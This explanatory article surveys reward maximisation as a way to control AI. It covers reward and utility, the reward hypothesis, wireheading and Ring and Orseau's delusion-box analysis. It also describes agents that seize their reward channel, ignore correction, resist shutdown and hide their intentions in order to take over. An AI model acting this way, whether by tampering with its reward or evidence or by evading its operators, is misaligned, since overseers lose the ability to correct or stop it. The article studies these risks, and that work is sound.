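# Reward maximisation as an objective for AI control, and whether any goal can be written as a reward

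## What rewards, utilities and goals are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to behave from a numerical score. Researchers call the program an agent and use the word environment for whatever it acts on. At each step, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a single number that is high when things have gone well and low when they have not. In chess, the action is a move, the observation is the board after the opponent's reply, and the reward is usually 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. The agent has to find out for itself, by trial or by planning, which moves lead to more reward.

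A state describes the situation fully enough that nothing earlier affects what can happen next. Many agents see only part of the state, so the history, which is the full sequence of actions and observations so far, matters for them. A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every state or, more generally, for every history.

The agent maximises the return, which is the sum of its rewards over time. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. Suppose a robot in a maze loses 1 point on each of its first two steps and gains 10 on the third, when it reaches the exit. At γ = 0.9 its return is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. At γ = 0.5 it is −1 − 0.5 + 2.5 = 1. If the robot could instead collect a single immediate reward of 2 for staying put, it would leave the maze at γ = 0.9 and stay at γ = 0.5, so the discount factor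 is part of the goal. When outcomes depend on chance, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average over the possible outcomes.

A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current state and action, and history-based if it can also depend on what came before. Several later arguments depend on this difference. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the task "always go in the same direction". A Markov reward for a step north can't depend on whether that step continues a straight line or breaks one. If it makes "always north" and "always east" both optimal, it also makes every policy that mixes the two optimal, including zigzags. The usual fix is state augmentation. If the state also records the first direction taken, a Markov reward can favour steps that match it. But the number of possible histories grows quickly. With ten possible action–observation pairs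 at each step, there are 10²⁰ histories after twenty steps. This is one reason why Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning.

### Signal, function and utility

People use "the reward" for at least two things, the reward signal and the reward function, and often confuse both with a utility function. The reward signal is the number the agent actually receives. The reward function is the rule meant to produce that number from what happens. A utility function scores whole histories or states of the world, whether or not the agent receives any number.

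*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) uses the example of a chess judge to distinguish reward from utility. The judge looks at the board and outputs the number that the true utility function assigns to it. That number then passes through the agent's sensor, which may change it. In this model the judge is always right. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) also allows for a gap between the reward function that engineers implement, typically a program on a nearby computer, and the one they intended. The table shows both gaps in the chess example, with a utility of 1 for a won board and −1 for a lost one.

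| What happens | Output of the reward function | Reward signal received | Utility of the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wins | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent loses | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| The agent loses after fixing its sensor to report 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| The agent loses, and a badly written rule pays 1 for capturing the queen | 1 | 1 | −1 |

In the third row, delivery failed even though the rule is correct, while in the fourth the rule is wrong and delivery worked as intended. An agent that looks only at the signal cannot distinguish either case from success.

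The forum post *Utility versus Reward function* points out that an agent never receives utility and can only make a good state of the world more likely. Everitt and Hutter express the difference between reward and utility in two formulas for the value of an action a. For a reward-maximising agent, the value is the sum of P(s | a) · P(r | s) · r over every resulting state s and every reward r the agent might receive. For a utility agent, it is the sum of P(s | a) · u(s) over every resulting state s, which does not include r. They compare this with the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers a lifetime of pleasant delusions. The reward maximiser would enter the machine and the utility agent would not. Reward still has a large practical advantage, because a designer can reward the agent in proportion to how satisfied he or she is. A utility function has to be written in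 advance in terms of the agent's internal picture of the world, which its designers may be unable to read.

A reward-maximising agent is a special case of a utility maximiser. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) describe an agent whose utility function scores the history at each step, and which maximises the discounted sum of those scores. If each observation includes a reward, and the score is always the last reward received, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning. Other utility functions can use the rest of the history. For example, one could give a low score to any history in which the agent has opened up its own sensor, even if the rewards after that were high.

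A utility function can also be converted into a reward function. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) give the agent a reward at each step equal to the change in the utility of its history. If the utility goes from 0 to 3, then down to 2, then up to 6, the rewards are 3, −1 and 4, which add up to 6, the utility of the whole history. This works for any utility function over finite histories, but the reward depends on the history, and computing it may require a complete memory of the past. *Utility versus Reward function* shows that when interaction never ends, every bounded, discounted reward function has an equivalent bounded utility function, but the reverse does not always hold. The equivalences that do hold also assume that the agent's probabilities are exactly right.

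### The reward hypothesis

The reward hypothesis is the claim that everything we mean by goals and purposes can usefully be thought of as getting as much total reward as possible, on average, where reward is a single number that the agent receives. According to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed it in 2004. Abel and colleagues, including the computer scientist Michael Littman, credit it to Sutton and Littman together.

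Sutton's thesis is about goals. Bowling and colleagues distinguish it from the later "reward is enough" hypothesis of David Silver and others, which is about intelligence and holds that its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They also explain why Sutton's thesis matters. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, so anyone who accepts both his definition and Sutton's thesis should conclude that solving reinforcement learning is sufficient for building AI.

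*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the hypothesis among the assumptions that the field takes for granted, and notes that its original purpose was to organise how people think about goals. It is too loose to prove or refute as stated, so Bowling and colleagues make each phrase precise. They define a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such preferences have a matching utility function exactly when they meet four consistency conditions. Bowling and colleagues take "well thought of" to mean that some reward function and discount put every pair of policies in the same order as the goal does. They find the word "received" ambiguous, because the agent might work out the reward from what it observes, or an outside observer might supply it. They call the goal subjective in the first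 case and objective in the second. They then ask what a goal has to be like for the hypothesis to hold.

### Three senses of "this reward expresses that goal"

Abel and colleagues describe the problem using Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, an agent that maximises whatever reward it gets. They separate the question of what Alice's task is from the question of whether she can find a reward that conveys it to Bob. Finding a reward settles only the second question. This distinction is useful, but "conveys" can still mean three different things.

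In the weakest sense, the optimality sense, a reward expresses Alice's goal if the behaviour she wants has the highest expected return. If her goal is one particular policy that picks a definite action in each state, such a reward always exists. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) constructs it by giving +1 whenever the agent takes the action that the policy prescribes and −1 whenever it does not. This is nearly useless for engineering, because Alice must already know the right action in every state before she can write the reward. Bowling and colleagues similarly object to defining goals by behaviour at all, because if the goal is already a policy, there is little left for intelligence to compute.

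In the ranking sense, the reward must order all policies, including the bad ones, as the goal does. Abel and colleagues use a grid with one goal square and one square on fire. With discounting, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else makes the quickest safe route optimal. A robot that walks straight into the fire and one that never leaves its starting square both score 0, though Alice surely prefers the second. A penalty of −1 for the fire ranks them correctly. The ranking matters in practice because real learners seldom reach the optimum, and it determines which failures count as better than others. Abel and colleagues also consider goals that only sort policies into acceptable and unacceptable, and goals that rank trajectories, which are particular sequences of states and actions.

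In the pursuit sense, writing a goal as a reward requires that an agent built or trained to maximise the reward actually pursues the goal. This is a claim about how a real machine behaves. Abel and colleagues stipulate that Bob maximises the reward faithfully, and they explicitly leave the dynamics of learning for later work. Pursuit can fail even when ranking succeeds. In the chess example, the judge's rule scores every board correctly, but an agent with a rigged sensor still has no reason to play well. Pursuit might also fail earlier, in training. *Utility ≠ Reward*, an essay on AI alignment, distinguishes a reinforcement-learning agent's reward signal from the agent's own "utility function". Training selects policies that have scored well, and a policy may have scored well while aiming at something other than the score.

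Much of the dispute about reward comes from confusing these senses. For example, the proof that every policy is optimal for some reward does not show that engineers can steer any machine by reward, because the proof does not involve machines. Similarly, a clever agent's ability to rig its sensor is not evidence that numbers cannot capture what people want, because the agent's reward function could be good even though its sensor was rigged. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats expressive range as only one of several questions about a language for goals, and notes that much of the history of reward has had more to do with how conveniently algorithms can compute with rewards.

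### Self-modification and wireheading

An agent that is part of the world it acts on can, in principle, act on itself. For example, a man on a diet might weigh himself every morning. If he turns the dial on the scales back five kilos, he has done something like wireheading, because he has changed the evidence he receives about his weight instead of losing weight. If he talks himself out of caring about his weight, that is self-modification, because the scales are still accurate but he no longer has the goal.

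An agent self-modifies when it changes its own future policy or utility function, whether deliberately or not. Everitt, Filan and colleagues count as self-modifying both a robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code and a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer, since both will act differently afterwards. Ordinary learning does not count, because a policy over histories already covers how the agent will respond to each thing it might experience. An agent that learns is therefore still following its original policy. In their chess example, the agent finds a bug in the text interface through which it submits moves, and uses it to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

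An agent that wireheads keeps its goal but corrupts its input. The chess agent that tampers with its sensor still aims for a high number, and gets one. The classic case in animals is a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner, who put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains and let the rats press a button to stimulate them. The rats pressed it until they forgot to eat and sleep. The standard formal model is the "delusion box", a device through which an agent can rewrite its own observations. Some writers use the word only for tampering with the program that computes the reward. That also fits the definition, as long as the program is outside the agent and the agent still aims for a high number.

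The first remaining question is whether reward maximisation is a sound way to control a system that can alter its own code, goals or reward. The second is whether every goal can be restated as reward maximisation and, if so, what the restatement proves. On control, one position is that a sufficiently capable reward maximiser will seize its own reward, and another is that an agent will keep its goal intact if it judges the future by its current goal. On restatement, some theorists prove that every goal meeting certain conditions of rationality has a matching reward, and others give examples of goals that have none. A fifth position is that the restatement is always possible, given enough freedom in describing the agent's situation, but tells us little. Two further disagreements underlie these arguments, about whether a goal is preserved when it is delivered as a reward signal and whether systems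 trained on reward come to seek it.

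## The case that a reward maximiser takes over its own reward

A designer can steer an agent with reward only while the agent depends on the designer for it. The strongest argument against this form of control assumes that the agent works exactly as intended, with no bug, badly written rule or change of goal, and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. It also assumes that the equipment producing the reward signal is part of the world the agent acts on, and that the agent is capable enough to discover this and reach the equipment. Tampering with the equipment is then one of the agent's possible actions, and it will often have the highest expected return, because doing the intended task rarely brings the maximum reward at every step. Everitt and Hutter conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor way to control generally intelligent agents, even though it works for moderately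 intelligent ones.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) contains a recent version of the argument. The usual theory of reinforcement learning places the reward mechanism outside the agent's environment, so the agent can get reward only by doing what the mechanism rewards. In practice, the reward is a number in the memory of a computer that is in the same world as the agent. The paper's analogy is a bear that does tricks for its trainer's fish as a cub but can take the fish once it is grown. Daniel Dewey argued for a similar conclusion in 2011, and Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne derived one from formal assumptions in 2022.

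### The delusion box and four agents

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a short mathematical paper by Ring and Orseau from 2011, shows most clearly how the argument works. Their agent is based on AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideally intelligent agent. It considers every computer program that might be generating its observations, discards those that its history contradicts, and weights the rest by how probable it thought them at the start. No real computer could run it, but Ring and Orseau accept this because only an uncomputable agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy, which makes it useful for studying the limits of agents that people could build.

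The agent picks its actions by looking ahead. Write h for the history so far, a for an action and o for the observation that follows. The value of taking a is the average value of the histories it could lead to:

v(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao), summed over every possible o.

Here ρ(o | ha) is the probability that the agent assigns to o. The value of a history is its own utility, multiplied by a weight for how far ahead it lies, plus the value of the best next action:

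v(h) = w · u(h) + max v(ha), taking the maximum over every possible a.

Changing the utility function u and the weights w gives different agents with the same intelligence.

Ring and Orseau then put a delusion box between the world and the agent's inputs. Each action now has two parts: an ordinary move in the "inner" environment, and a small program that the box runs on the next observation before the agent receives it. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent does not know in advance that its actions have this second part, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to be confident that the box exists. The box stands for any way an agent might control its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward. Ring and Orseau compare four agents.

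| Agent | Utility of a history | Future steps that count | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | A fixed number of coming steps, all equally | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when its observations show that it has reached its goal, otherwise 0 | All of them, each counting half as much as the one before | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicts its next observation correctly, otherwise 0 | A fixed number of coming steps, all equally | Yes |
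| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the prior probability of all the environments that still fit the history | Only one step, a fixed distance ahead | Not consistently |

The reward-seeking agent needs only a trivial program. Its reward is one component of its observation, so it programs the box to replace that component with 1 and leave the rest unchanged.

How sure does it have to be that the box exists? Let P be the probability it assigns to the box, and let r be the average reward it expects from honest work if there is a box. Trying the box is worth at least P × 1, because the reward is 1 at every step if the box exists and cannot fall below 0 if it does not. Honest work is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, because even in a world without a box the reward cannot exceed 1. The agent must therefore prefer the box once

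P > P × r + 1 − P.

Collecting the terms in P gives P × (2 − r) > 1, so the agent uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not before.

The threshold is 0.5 when honest work yields no reward (r = 0), 0.67 when r is 0.5, and 0.91 when r is 0.9. It rises because an agent that already gets a high reward has little to gain from the box. At r = 0, the possible gain and loss are equal, so even odds that the box exists are enough. At r = 0.9, the box adds only 0.1 per step, while trying a box that isn't there loses 1 in the worst case, so the agent needs odds of ten to one.

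The derivation assumes the case least favourable to the box, so the agent may start to prefer the box at a P lower than 0.91. For example, suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.9 whether or not there is a box, and a failed attempt to use the box still yields 0.5. The agent then prefers the box when P + 0.5 × (1 − P) > 0.9, which means P > 0.8.

Rewarding the agent highly for good behaviour delays the takeover but does not stop an agent that is nearly certain. At r = 0.99 the threshold is 0.99, and an agent that has watched the box work could easily be more certain than that. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) restates the bound and notes that exploration can bring P arbitrarily close to 1. However, Ring and Orseau assume this exploration rather than deriving it. Agents of this type sometimes stop exploring too early, and one that never experiments with its inputs could stay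 below the threshold forever.

The goal-seeking agent uses the box sooner. Its utility depends only on its observations, so it can have the box display any sequence that counts as success. Suppose three observations are enough to show success, but really reaching the goal takes ten steps. Each step of delay halves the value, so the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1/128. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to avoid prediction errors. A complicated world causes errors while the agent is still learning about it, but a box that repeats a simple pattern causes none. The agent therefore uses the box once it thinks one is more likely than not to exist.

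The knowledge-seeking agent behaves differently because it gains utility by ruling out possible environments. It wrote the box's program, so the output tells it nothing new about the world outside. Ring and Orseau argue that it will not use the box consistently, and conclude that this kind of agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. This is not much help for controlling an agent, since someone who wants a chess player or a cleaner cannot get one by building an agent that seeks knowledge. Hibbard similarly objects that the agent's utility function is very specialised.

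The results for the other agents show that the problem is wider than reward. An agent with a fixed goal and no reward signal also deludes itself if its observations define success. Hibbard points out that Ring and Orseau's results concern utilities defined only on observations. In two worked examples, he prevents the agent from deluding itself by defining utility over its learned model of the world, so that it needs accurate observations to do well. The argument therefore counts against any goal that the agent can satisfy by changing its evidence. Reward is the most important case because it is evidence of this kind and is the usual way of training agents.

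### When the environment can rewrite the agent

So far nothing can harm the agent. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explains that an ordinary AIXI agent cannot be harmed either. Nothing in the environment can overwrite its fixed policy, so it acts on the environment from outside, like a person playing a video game.

Ring and Orseau remove this protection in the second half of their paper. They store the agent's code inside the inner environment, which can read and change it, while an infinitely fast computer outside runs whatever code is stored there. An action now has a third part, a proposal for the agent's next code, and the environment returns the code that will actually run. The agent can therefore "die" in the sense that other code replaces it.

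For comparison, they introduce a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at every step on which its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. This goal can make an agent overcautious. In one of their examples, the environment deletes the agent's program for a single step whenever the agent takes a certain action. After enough deletions, the survival agent never takes that action again, so it will not find out if the action later becomes harmless.

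They then argue that the best possible reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like the best possible survival agent. The argument relies on several special assumptions:

- The code can only ever be the original program or one "simpleton" program, which always makes the same move and sets the box to output 0.
- The true reward also appears in another part of the observation, so the agent can overwrite its reward without losing any information.
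- Both agents already know their environment and act optimally in it, so neither has to learn.
- Both weigh future steps in the same way.
- The box works reliably, and the inner environment has no access to the program running in it.

The agent sets its reward to 1 as long as its original code is running, and the reward is 0 if the simpleton replaces that code. This matches the survival agent's utility function, which is 1 exactly when the code is intact. Two agents with the same utilities, weights and knowledge choose the same actions.

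The argument depends heavily on the assumption about the two programs. Suppose there were a third program that also set the reward to 1 but otherwise acted quite differently. The reward-seeking agent would lose no reward by turning into it, while the survival agent would resist. The argument therefore supports the claim that the agent protects its stream of high rewards, and protects its code only as far as those rewards depend on it. This is a narrower claim than "reward maximisers want to survive", though the behaviour it describes is still a problem for anyone who wants to switch the agent off.

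The range of possible rewards also affects whether an agent has reason to protect itself. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines death as receiving no more observations, and proves that agents like AIXI value it the same as a permanent reward of 0. An agent that expects ten more steps at a reward of 0.6 each values living at 6 and dying at 0, so it avoids death. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, living is worth −4 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent seeks death. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where the rewards never stop, the subtraction would not change the agent's behaviour. With rewards between −1 and 0, an agent with a delusion box could at best set its reward to 0, which is worth the same to it as death, so it would have no reason to guard itself.

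Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest a tripwire by which an agent would destroy itself once it became capable of doing so. They admit that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to assume that a learning agent will come to behave like the optimal one. But Martin and colleagues also prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, along the path it takes, falls towards zero even when the true risk does not. The agent only ever observes histories in which it survived, so its estimate of the risk falls each time it survives a danger. It may still believe that jumping off a cliff would kill it, as long as it has never jumped. A learning agent could therefore become careless about dangers it has survived while still guarding against those it has avoided.

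Ring and Orseau present most of their results as "statements" supported by "arguments" and give proofs only where they can. Hibbard also notes that the arguments about the delusion box are not complete proofs. The bound on P is simple arithmetic and holds up well, but the survival result is best read as a worked example of an incentive. Later work has not settled how to model an agent that is part of its environment. A 2012 follow-up by Orseau and Ring reduces the agent to a collection of bits in the computation that runs the universe, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions can be a useful theory of intelligence.

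### Three reasons this matters for control

A better reward function does not solve the problem, because the agent is trying to raise a number rather than change the world, like the chess agent that rigs its sensor. According to *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), designers can fix ordinary loopholes by specifying the reward better, but preventing wireheading requires systems in which the agent cannot control its reward signal at all. A penalty for tampering also fails if it arrives through the channel that the agent has learned to rewrite.

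The takeover also leaves the designer unable to correct the agent. Before it, a designer who dislikes the agent's behaviour can lower the reward, and the agent will change what it does. Afterwards, the box outputs 1 whatever the designer sends. Under Ring and Orseau's assumptions, the agent can still read the true reward in the rest of its observation, so it could know that the designer was displeased and have no reason to respond. Ring and Orseau compare its use of the box to human drug use, except that this agent keeps its ability to reason and take in information. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, by contrast, have to replace their observations with invented ones, so they can no longer see their real environment.

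The third reason is that the agent now has something to protect. Suppose it has set its reward to 1 for the next 1,000 steps, and there is a 1% chance that its operators will notice halfway through and switch it off. The expected loss is 0.01 × 500 = 5. A chess agent that had not taken over its reward would have to weigh any precaution against the games it could be winning in the meantime. The agent with the box gets 1 at every step regardless of what else it does, so it gives up no reward by taking precautions, and even a very small risk is worth removing.

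*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* extends this reasoning to a takeover scenario, which it calls speculative. If people would stop the tampering once they noticed it, the agent has reason to hide its intentions until it can no longer be stopped. To keep the rewards coming for as long as possible, it also needs electricity, spare parts and some control over whoever supplies them. The conclusion holds only if the agent plans far ahead, has the power to carry out such a plan, and pursues the reward signal. The last condition is a claim about what training produces, and working out what an ideal reward maximiser would do cannot settle it.

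These reasons do not always apply together. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead could seize its reward and stop responding to its designer, yet have almost no reason to guard that reward.

### Would a self-rewarding agent be harmless?

For the master's thesis *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) built small versions of AIXI that run in a web browser. In one demonstration, the agent searches a maze for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile lets it alter its sensors so that every observation carries the largest reward the program can handle, about 10¹⁶. The agent searches normally until this tile comes within its planning horizon of six steps, then heads straight for it. After that, every action is equally good, so the agent has no incentive to do anything useful. Aslanides built the maze to illustrate the incentive to alter the sensors, so the result confirms that the agent computes what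 the theory predicts but provides little evidence about other systems.

One objection is that if a capable reward maximiser can satisfy itself as easily as this idle agent does, a hackable reward may be a safeguard. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach put this idea half-jokingly as the "Lebowski theorem": a superintelligent AI will never take on anything harder than hacking its own reward. On this view, the machine would stop improving itself as soon as it could reach its reward, well before it became dangerous. Making reward channels more secure would then be a mistake, because the machine would have to become more capable to break into them.

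The main reply is the survival argument. Aslanides's agent is idle because nothing in the maze can switch it off or take its reward away, so all its actions are equally good. The smallest threat to its reward would make some actions better than others. An agent that cared about a long future and knew that people could interrupt its reward would have a reason to act, and no competing task. It could not solve the problem by changing its own beliefs until it felt safe, because it would judge that plan by its current beliefs, according to which false confidence does not prevent a shutdown.

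The objection also has a practical weakness, because an idle machine is useless to the people who built it. Even if they didn't care about safety, they would have a commercial reason to switch it off and try another design, or to protect the reward channel better, and they would do so. Idleness therefore can't be relied on as a safeguard for long.

Still, the objection holds for some agents. An agent with a short horizon, or one whose reward nobody could interrupt, might well do nothing harmful. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* builds on this. It proposes that developers consider giving AI systems what they want when doing so takes little, since refusing needlessly makes a cooperative situation adversarial. Some forms of reward-seeking are the leading candidates for preferences to satisfy this way.

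Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether limiting how much reward tampering can bring makes it unattractive. The agents had artificial "needs" that built up over time, and they received reward for relieving them. Whatever an agent did, this reward could total no more than 0.75 per episode. Some agents also had an action that reset their needs directly. The task was to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Agents learned to solve it in 2 of 80 training runs with the reset action and 71 of 80 without it.

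Solving the task gives a total reward of more than 0.75 on every layout that Metoyer checked, so the best policy resets its needs once or twice and then solves the task. The learning algorithm failed to find that policy, so the result doesn't confirm Ring and Orseau's prediction. Limiting the reward removed the incentive to abandon the task but not the behaviour. A penalty of 0.1 per reset restored success in every run of one version of the task. An analysis of optimal agents can therefore miss tampering that a real learner develops by accident.

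*Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, by Anders and Alex, proposes a deliberate version of the safety valve for language models. If flawed training is going to make a model seek reward, they would prefer it to acquire a mild desire to score well on the current task. Once the model is in use, its developers would tell it that it will receive the maximum score as long as it does not behave dangerously. In terms of the delusion box, this sets r to 1, so the threshold 1/(2 − r) is also 1 and tampering cannot increase the reward.

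But if the model gets the reward for any acceptable behaviour, the reward no longer helps it choose among them. Its other motives would have to determine that choice, and Anders and Alex are unsure whether good ones would survive the training. They also worry that a satisfied model would lose the drive to persist with hard problems. The proposal works only if the model cares about nothing beyond the current task and believes its developers' promise. Ring and Orseau's agent, which counts rewards over many future steps, would still have a reason to make sure nobody could break the promise.

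## The case for agents that judge the future by their present goal

An agent that can edit its own program does not need a delusion box, because it can replace its goal with one that anything satisfies. According to the view in this section, the danger comes from building an agent that evaluates changes to itself in the wrong way, not from the ability to self-modify.

The view goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), a paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. A change to an agent's goal affects everything the agent does afterwards, so an agent that looks ahead will be very careful about such changes. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference presentation, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist gave it the goal of burning books, it would work against everything it used to want. It would consider the arsonist's suggestion while it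 still loved books, so it would have every reason to refuse. More generally, an agent best maximises its utility by making sure that its future self maximises the same utility.

Omohundro allows three exceptions, which all arise because a utility function is physically stored somewhere in the world. An agent whose goal is for its stored utility function to read zero would overwrite the function. An agent short of memory might delete parts of the function it never expects to use. And an agent in a conflict might gain by adding a desire for revenge and showing it to its opponent, because this would make its threats credible.

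Omohundro also doubts that engineers can stop a capable agent from modifying itself. If its goal favours a change, it will look for a way around any barrier, for example by building a second machine to run the forbidden computation. It would be more reliable to build an agent whose goal gives it no reason to make harmful changes.

### Three ways to score a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned Omohundro's argument into a model and looked for the conditions under which it fails. Every action in the model has two parts. One acts on the world, like a chess move, and the other picks the agent's policy or utility function for the next step. An agent that wants to stay as it is picks the one it already has. The model deliberately exaggerates the agent's powers by letting it make any rewrite at any time without giving up a move. If even this agent leaves its goal alone, weaker agents of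 the same design should too. Utilities lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on what happens in the world, so the act of rewriting carries no penalty.

Once an agent can rewrite itself, the instruction to maximise expected discounted utility is ambiguous in two ways. The agent could evaluate later steps with its current utility function or with the one it will have by then. It also has to assume something about which policy will choose its later actions.

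A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that point. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions, even if it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but expects whatever policy it has installed to choose its later actions.

Suppose the chess agent that can replace its utility function with "return 1" has a discount factor of 0.9, and that it earns 0.6 per step by its original function if it keeps that function. A steady score of x per step is then worth x + 0.9x + 0.81x + ... = x/(1 − 0.9), or 10x. After the replacement, every move would seem equally good to the agent, so it would play carelessly and earn perhaps 0.1 per step by the original function.

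| Agent | Utility function used for future steps | Policy it expects to follow | Value of honest play | Value of installing "return 1" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Present or future (the result is the same) | 6 | 10 | Installs it |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present one | Whichever it has installed | 6 | 1 | Declines |

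Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove a theorem for each agent. For the hedonistic agent, rewriting its utility to a constant 1 is optimal in every situation. Utility cannot exceed 1 per step, so no plan can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and the rewrite reaches that limit. They warn that reinforcement learning can lead to this design, because it builds agents to optimise whatever score they have at each step. The model does not determine whether the agent, once it has rewritten itself, would act only to survive and keep receiving its score or would be indifferent to being switched off.

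The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification. If two policies differ only in one self-modification, it predicts the same moves, observations and scores for both, so it gives them the same value. It has no reason to damage itself or to avoid doing so. A Mars rover whose model of the world leaves out its own computer could drive into a rock for this reason.

The realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself. Suppose its first policy is optimal by its original utility function, taking into account what later policies will do. If it installed a successor that acted worse in some situation it considers possible, it would expect a lower total utility than if it had kept its present policy, which contradicts the assumption that its first policy is optimal. The same reasoning applies to each later choice of successor. The agent can still install a faster program that makes equally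 good moves. The guarantee covers only the histories that the agent brings about, so a later policy may be poor in situations that the agent's choices rule out.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues admit that the realistic agent's good performance is nearly a tautology, because they measure performance by the original utility function, which is what the agent maximises. The theorem's main contribution is that it covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. Hibbard had proved earlier that an agent will not modify itself if it changes only for a strict improvement. His result depends heavily on that condition, under which even an ignorant agent would leave itself unchanged, because no rewrite ever looks like an improvement to it.

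The model also assumes that the agent knows what each rewrite will do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) shows that no agent could know this for every possible rewrite. Under certain conditions on how programs get rewritten, no algorithm can always decide whether a program will keep a given property after the next rewrite. The proof uses Rice's theorem, the result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, a non-trivial question about what the program computes.

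This limits what an agent can check, but it does not show that self-modifying agents are unsafe. A realistic agent does not have to evaluate every possible program, because it can limit itself to rewrites whose effects it can prove. For example, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a self-improving agent, edits its code only after proving that the edit will raise its expected utility. It must therefore reject useful rewrites that it cannot prove to be useful.

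### Keeping the goal but faking the evidence

The chess agent's utility function is the reward it received. The realistic agent will not replace that function, but it might alter the chessboard program so that it reports a win at every step. The agent's present utility function gives that future 1 per step, for a total of 10, compared with 6 for honest play. Everitt, Filan and colleagues concede this in a footnote. Their theorem shows that the agent will not change its utility function, but it does not cover the input to that function. If the agent's present goal is to receive reward, judging the future by that goal gives no protection against wireheading.

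Omohundro had already said that a machine's vulnerability to wireheading depends on how its designers formulate its utility function. A chess robot might count its wins in a memory register. If its goal is to maximise that count, it can increase the number without playing, but changing the register achieves nothing if its goal is to win games in the world. A machine has direct access only to its observations, however, so a designer still has to specify how to compute a utility that depends on the world.

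Hibbard proposes that the agent first learn a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and compute its utility from that model. He compares this with how he cares about his dogs. He can't see or hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about their well-being in this mental picture. Watching a film changes what he sees but not what he believes about the dogs.

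In the second of his two worked examples, the environment contains a switch. Every fourth step the switch takes a random new value, on or off, and keeps it for the next three steps. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its last action correctly predicted the switch, and 0 otherwise. It can observe the switch, but it can also override its observation with any value. If it doesn't use the override, it predicts correctly on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it keeps the override on, it can't observe the switch and averages 0.5.

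The agent therefore leaves the override off. If its utility were 1 whenever its prediction matched its observation, it could fake a match every time and average 1. The actual agent also maximises utility, but false observations make it worse at doing so.

Hibbard gives examples rather than a proof about a broad class of agents. Designers must also describe what the utility is about before the agent has learned its model. If they specify "1 when John Smith is healthy", the agent must then find John Smith and his health in a model that did not exist when they wrote the description. The description might match nothing in the model, or several things. Finally, if the agent could predict its world perfectly, it would no longer need its observations and would lose this reason to keep them accurate, although it would still gain nothing by faking them.

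*Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2013) surveyed the literature and concluded that, despite such proposals, wireheading remained unsolved for rational, self-improving machines above a certain level of ability.

### Two kinds of tampering

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues treat changing the reward function and corrupting its input as separate problems. An agent tampers with the reward function if it improperly influences the program that computes its reward or the feedback that trains this program. For example, some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent might use it to set its own score. An agent tampers with the inputs if it leaves the program alone but feeds it false information. A self-driving car would do this if it used a bug in its GPS receiver to appear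 to have arrived.

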